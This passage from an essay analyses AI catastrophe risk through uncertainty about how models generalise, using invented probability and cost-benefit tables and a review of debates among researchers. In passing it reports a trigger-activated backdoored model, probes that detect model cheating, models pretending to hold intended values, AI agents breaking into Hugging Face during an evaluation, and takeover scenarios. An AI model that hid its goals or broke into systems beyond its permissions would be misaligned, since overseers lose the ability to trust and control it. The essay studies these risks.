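Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor models in use, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding networks in full. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of adjustable values. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if people understood the individual neurons, a lot of work would remain before anyone could predict how they would combine in a situation the network has never met.

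That last problem limits how far interpretability can replace behavioural evidence. Researchers can examine a network's activity only on inputs they can give it, and a mechanism that a real opportunity would activate may be inactive on all of them. In the Truthful AI model that needed a trigger, for example, the mechanism behind the wider misbehaviour was inactive without the trigger. Detectors have the same weakness. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies cheating and built probes to detect it, but whether those probes would also respond to an attempted takeover is another question about generalisation.

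Interpretability can still narrow the possibilities where more tests of the same kind cannot. Two systems with identical test results may differ internally, and a researcher who can see this can treat them differently. Lindsey's team also wants to use interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Researchers can test this on safe inputs by using a model's internals to predict how it will behave in an unfamiliar setting, then running the model there. The early attempts described in the previous section were only moderately accurate.

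## What uncertainty does to the misalignment argument and to the stakes

Nobody can yet reliably predict, from tests or from a model's internals, how a powerful AI system would behave in a truly novel situation. This weakens the misalignment argument, because all five of its premises must be true for it to work. The probability of catastrophe it supports therefore can't be higher than the probability of its least probable premise. For example, if someone gives a 50% chance to premise 3, that a system's aims in novel situations will differ from the intended ones, the argument can support at most a 50% chance of catastrophe.

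The other 50% also includes bad outcomes, since people could use well-behaved systems to do terrible things. Losing confidence in an argument for catastrophe removes one reason to expect it without giving us a reason to expect a good outcome.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose developers have built AI systems powerful enough to threaten human control, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe. She divides her belief between good generalisation, bad generalisation and having no idea, and guesses how likely catastrophe is in each case. If $w_i$ is her weight on case $i$ and $c_i$ is the chance of catastrophe in that case, then

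$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_i w_i\,c_i .$$

All the numbers below are invented.

| Case | Weight | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises badly | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Generalises well | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Unknown | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.405 |

So the forecaster should expect catastrophe with a probability of about 41%. The result changes a lot with the weights:

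| Badly | Well | Unknown | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 86% |

The forecaster gets an extreme overall probability of catastrophe only if she is extremely confident about how AI systems will generalise. Even if bad generalisation made catastrophe 99% certain, she would need to put at least 94% on bad generalisation to reach an overall probability of 95%. To get below 1%, she would need to put about 97% on good generalisation, even if good generalisation reduced the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%.

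However, someone can also be confident of safety without any opinion about generalisation. If they see only a 2% chance that anyone will ever build such powerful systems, their overall probability is 0.8%. Confident pessimists cannot avoid the question this way within the misalignment argument, because doubt about any premise lowers the probability of its conclusion. Even the argument from the failure of trial and error depends on how systems generalise.

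The total also depends on the 0.3 in the "unknown" row. If the forecaster guessed 0.05 there, her total would fall from 41% to 31%, and if she guessed 0.6 it would rise to 53%. If she put all her weight on "unknown", the total would equal her guess. Admitting ignorance about generalisation therefore doesn't produce a probability, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over what to assume when we don't know.

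### Three conclusions

People draw at least three different conclusions from arguments about advanced AI, and doubt about generalisation affects each differently.

| Conclusion | What has to be true | How sure one has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is likely | All five premises | All five together are more likely than not |
| Catastrophe is plausible enough to work on | All five premises, or some other route to catastrophe | The chance isn't negligible, and work can reduce it |
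| Advanced AI matters enormously | Premise 1, and people use the systems widely | Fairly sure of these, with no view on generalisation |

The argument makes catastrophe likely only if its premises are very secure. If each of the five has an 87% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than that. According to *The title is reasonable*, their book confidently states that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, though it makes no confident claim about when that might happen. Their position takes premise 1 for granted and treats the other four as close to certain.

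The case for working on the problem holds up under far more doubt. If each premise has only a 40% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them are true is about 1%, which may still justify a lot of effort. Shah accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith's estimates of the risk, first 5% and later more than 10%, also support it without implying that catastrophe is likely.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, commenting on Ngo's report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, distinguished the claim that advanced AI will be enormously important from the claim that it will go badly by default. Someone can accept the first, high-stakes claim with no idea how AI systems will generalise, because a system that runs much of the economy matters whether it behaves well or badly.

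The economist Tyler Cowen accepts the claim that the stakes are high but not the misalignment argument. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he calls AI a major, transformational advance and compares it to the printing press. But he recommends "radical agnosticism" about where it will lead, and thinks every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it, but opposes slowing AI down, partly because intelligence could help with other existential risks. So we can't infer from the high stakes alone whether to speed up AI development or stop it.

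### When a precaution is worth its cost

Cost-benefit analysis gives a condition for acting under uncertainty. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe, $L$ the loss if it happens, $r$ the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes, and $K$ the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth taking if

$$p \times L \times r > K .$$

In another invented example, a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and society is willing to pay $5 million to save one life, so $L$ is $40,000 trillion. A research programme costs $10 billion and removes a thousandth of the risk. A long halt to AI development costs $400 trillion in lost benefits and removes a tenth of the risk.

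| Precaution | Cost | Benefit if $p$ = 40.5% | Benefit if $p$ = 1% | Benefit if $p$ = 0.01% | Worth it if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $10 billion | $16 trillion | $400 billion | $4 billion | 0.025% |
| Halt | $400 trillion | $1,620 trillion | $40 trillion | $0.4 trillion | 10% |

The research passes at both 40.5% and 1%, but the halt passes only at 40.5%. Some disagreements about the risk therefore matter less than they seem to. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. With these invented costs, both groups should fund the research even though their estimates differ 250-fold, and they should disagree only about the halt.

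An average can also hide useful information. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that a single average is misleading when the probabilities behind it are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The forecaster's 41% is an average that includes a case, given a weight of 0.3, where the chance of catastrophe is only 5%. In that case, the halt would cost $400 trillion and bring $200 trillion of benefit, so society would be $200 trillion better off not halting. Finding out beforehand whether that case is the true one would therefore be worth $0.3 \times 200 = 60$ trillion dollars. Real methods are far from giving such a clear answer, but the uncertainty is itself a reason to study generalisation.

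### What to assume when nobody knows

Many pessimists would put a high number in the "unknown" row because they think people would be happy with very few of the possible futures. Similarly, we can be confident that the coastlines of a distant planet nobody has seen don't match a map of Earth, because very few possible coastlines do. On this view, anyone who expects AI to produce an acceptable future has to show why.

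Critics reply that this argument is circular. It assumes that most of the aims an AI system might have are unlimited in scope, so that nearly all of them end in disaster, but nobody understands the range of possible aims well enough to know that. They also object that the argument relies on counting possible aims, which shows little without some idea of which ones training is likely to produce.

The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as evidence of safety. In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. Alexander imagines a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trading technology or buying uranium, but killing everyone wouldn't have a 1% probability just because it was one of the hundred.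 Past cases don't settle the risk from AI either. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also says that each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Cowen has a better defence than Alexander allows. One participant in the discussion of *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* reads Cowen as saying that our civilisation depends on being optimistic about uncertainty that nobody can quantify. That optimism may have served people well as a policy for acting under ignorance, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

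Alexander's own rule is that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows that the rule can give different answers depending on how a problem is divided. He discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity is destroyed only if four layers of protection all fail: a technical barrier to very powerful AI, a ban on it, alignment, and oversight. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. But some kinds of oversight would use aligned AI and so couldn't work once alignment had failed. If half of the possible kinds are like that, oversight's chance of failing rises to 75% and the total to 9.4%. One could instead add a fifth layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, which halves the original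 figure to 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate ways, each with a 50% chance of failing, the total falls to 0.4%.

All these figures come from someone who claims to know only how the layers are related. They differ by a factor of more than 20 because the divisions differ, so neither optimists nor pessimists can derive their number from ignorance alone.

Lohn suggests reporting the ignorance instead of hiding it in one probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence in favour of rolling a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack one. If you judged by the sides you had seen, you would put the probability at 1/3. For AI, an expert could divide her confidence between catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. The sceptics' 0.1% and the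 concerned group's 25% could then come from the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%:

| Group | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The probability here is the first column divided by the sum of the first two, so it leaves out ignorance. In this imagined case, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Nobody asked the real groups for such figures, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that they also differ in Belief.

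His distinction also shows why plausibility alone can't justify much work. A claim about which people know nothing has a Plausibility of 100%, and there are endlessly many such claims. "Plausible enough to work on" has to mean that some evidence supports the claim. Experiments such as CoinRun and emergent misalignment provide some evidence of misalignment, though not at anything like catastrophic scale.

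A similar dispute arises in policy debates. *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that AI developers should have to show that their models are safe, much as American drug companies must satisfy the regulator before they can sell a drug. A regulator can demand this without believing that most new drugs are harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that those who want governments to restrict people's freedom must justify the restriction. Both rules decide who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and neither is evidence about how probable a catastrophe is.

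The phrase "by default" also causes confusion. *Senses of alignment by default* describes one version of alignment by default in which dangerous misalignment is technically possible, but companies avoid releasing misaligned systems because they don't want to harm their customers or themselves. Someone who believes this can favour light regulation without thinking that training usually produces good aims. This version is a claim about premise 5 more than premise 3.

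Optimists may also expect the record to date to continue by default, since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. *Don't Worry* warns against extending "it can't happen" beyond the conditions in which people have tested it. Extending the claim would be safe if the conditions couldn't change or if the result extended smoothly to new ones. Neither was true of nuclear chain reactions, because physicists learned to slow neutrons with moderators and to make plutonium. Likewise, AI systems that are too unreliable to do serious harm may be poor evidence about more reliable ones.

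### Multiplying the stages

Splitting catastrophe into premises and multiplying their probabilities can make it seem too unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 estimated a 2% chance that Donald Trump would become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's estimates implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination.

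Forecasters can easily make the usual mistakes with AI too. They may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages had happened, or treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. People also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

For the misalignment argument, failing to update is probably the most serious of these, because how systems generalise affects several premises at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is "hard", with premises 3, 4 and 5 each 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is "easy", with each of them 10% likely. Taken separately, every premise has a probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct figure is

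$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.365,$$

almost three times as high. If premise 3 turns out to be true, the world is probably a hard one, and the other two become more likely.

A real estimate shows how hard this is to judge. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that people will eventually build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training will fail to align them, a 30% chance that better methods will fail too, a 40% chance that people won't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the systems could then succeed. These multiply to 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, criticises the review.

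The blogger knew about the fallacy and said he had taken the failure of earlier stages into account. Harms doubts that he updated enough. If the failure of ordinary training made the blogger see a 60% chance that better methods would fail too, and a 60% chance that people would miss their chance to shut the systems down, his answer would be 7.8%. Harms also points to routes that the list omits, such as one rogue system among many aligned ones, or people gradually losing control without any takeover. The blogger gave misuse a separate 8%.

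Still, multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and calling it a fallacy doesn't show that any particular result is too low. Pessimists can misuse the method as well. If survival requires 24 safeguards to work, and each has a 95% chance, multiplying as if they were independent gives humanity a 29% chance, but safeguards that depend on the same research would tend to succeed or fail together. Harms gives a similar example, in which someone assigns a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years and gets a 63% chance of extinction.

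Bentham's Bulldog considers himself an optimist, but he puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6% and finds that appalling. He thinks it means people are more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car crash, and he urges readers to work on alignment. On his estimate, catastrophe is very unlikely, but the risk is more than high enough to justify the research programme in the earlier example.

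### Whether the stakes survive

Doubt about how AI systems generalise doesn't undermine the claim that the stakes are high. But that claim is a reason for precaution only if AI will gain great influence, catastrophe has a non-negligible probability, and people can do something useful about it. Sceptics have objections to each of these conditions.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions both how much influence dangerous systems would have and how likely disaster is. A system that always does whatever maximises some fixed measure of success has reason to seek control of everything, but no physical system can do the calculations this requires. Real systems lie on a range, with a thermostat at one end and, towards the other, a machine that upgrades your house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Customers may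 prefer systems well short of that end, for the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace pictured an economy where most demand was for systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. Companies have since moved quickly towards agents that carry out long tasks. But Grace also argued that an agent could pursue a goal the way a person tries to make a supermarket chain profitable, without seizing every possible means of doing so, and that remains unsettled.

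Grace also asks how close an AI system's values have to be to ours. People's values differ, and few of us think the future is lost if someone with different values shapes it. If training gives a system values within or near the ordinary human range, small errors may not matter. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks wrong, but image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave it out.

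The face example is good evidence that learned concepts are not usually missing whole parts. It is weaker evidence about novel situations, because people judge the generator on faces like those it was trained on, and a powerful system might create situations where nobody has ever applied the concept. Grace also accepts that her argument fails if training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything. She presents her points as gaps that someone may be able to fill, so they weaken the claim that catastrophe is likely more than they weaken the case for working to prevent it.

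Thorstad similarly argues that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but harmlessly so. For misalignment to lead to catastrophe, the system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed disempowerment. He thinks known examples of misgeneralisation are far less severe. One famous worry is that a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible would give everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, it refused and said its goal would be to save lives without needless harm.

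That answer shows that the model understood what people want, which makes the crude version of the worry less convincing. But an answer in a chat is poor evidence of what a system would do as an agent with real options. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face over an evaluation presumably came from models that could have explained why people shouldn't do such things. Still, the break-in was far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so it does not meet Thorstad's demand for evidence of that degree of misalignment.

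Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflict doesn't imply destruction. Nation states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often fight, but nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. That conclusion would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of those who control them. He is answering Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who seem to him to assume that AI will destroy humanity by default unless training on human feedback prevents it. He doesn't claim to know what goals future systems will have, and calls his own suggestions about them speculative.

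Perhaps the objection with the most direct consequences for governments is that nobody can justify the probabilities in these calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider how a forecaster might try. Insurers use records of similar drivers, but there are no records of events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and in a months-long tournament in 2022 they disagreed. The median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records, and few participants changed their minds.

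A good forecasting record wouldn't help much either, because it's hard to tell from one whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which is better using one common scoring method, and about a trillion using another. They also think that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, which could raise the estimates.

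They particularly object to using such numbers in expected-value calculations. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, a minute probability is enough to justify almost anything, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the earlier example had counted a million times as many people as are alive today, the research programme would be worth its cost at a probability of one in four billion, and evidence would hardly matter. Counting only living people, as the example did, avoids this, but the programme then needs a probability above 0.025%, which Narayanan and Kapoor would say nobody can establish.

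One reply is that policy decisions imply an estimate even when nobody states one. A government that turns down the research programme is acting as if the probability is below 0.025%, or as if the research would achieve less than its supporters think. Another is that uncertainty also affects the case against restricting AI development. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, Aryeh Englander points out that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently expect restrictions to increase existential risk, although they say nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he suggests that policies should also help if it is high.

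These replies answer only part of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. Their main concern is that a democratic government imposing large costs must be able to explain why, and an expert's guess of 10% does little to explain it. This matters more for a halt than for a research grant. The most expensive precautions need high probabilities to justify them, and high probabilities depend most on confident claims about generalisation.

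Finally, a precaution has to work, and $r$ may be even harder to estimate than $p$. Another commenter on the essay points out that climate scientists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is also part of making a good product. Cowen doubts that countries could cooperate on slowing AI down. Grossi describes a scenario in which $r$ is negative. Governments ban research on powerful AI after a frightening accident, and funding disappears. Someone builds it anyway, mostly by letting AI systems improve themselves, and by then the methods for controlling it are out of date. If a halt raised the risk, a larger $L$ would strengthen the case against halting.

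The value of alignment research also depends on generalisation. If nothing researchers learn from safe situations carried over to dangerous ones, testing and correcting today's systems would achieve very little, however high the stakes. Complete agnosticism about generalisation would therefore weaken the case for such research as well as the case for doom. Patterns found in the side effects of fine-tuning are some evidence against complete agnosticism, because they show that behaviour in one setting can help predict behaviour in another, at least when both settings are safe enough to test.
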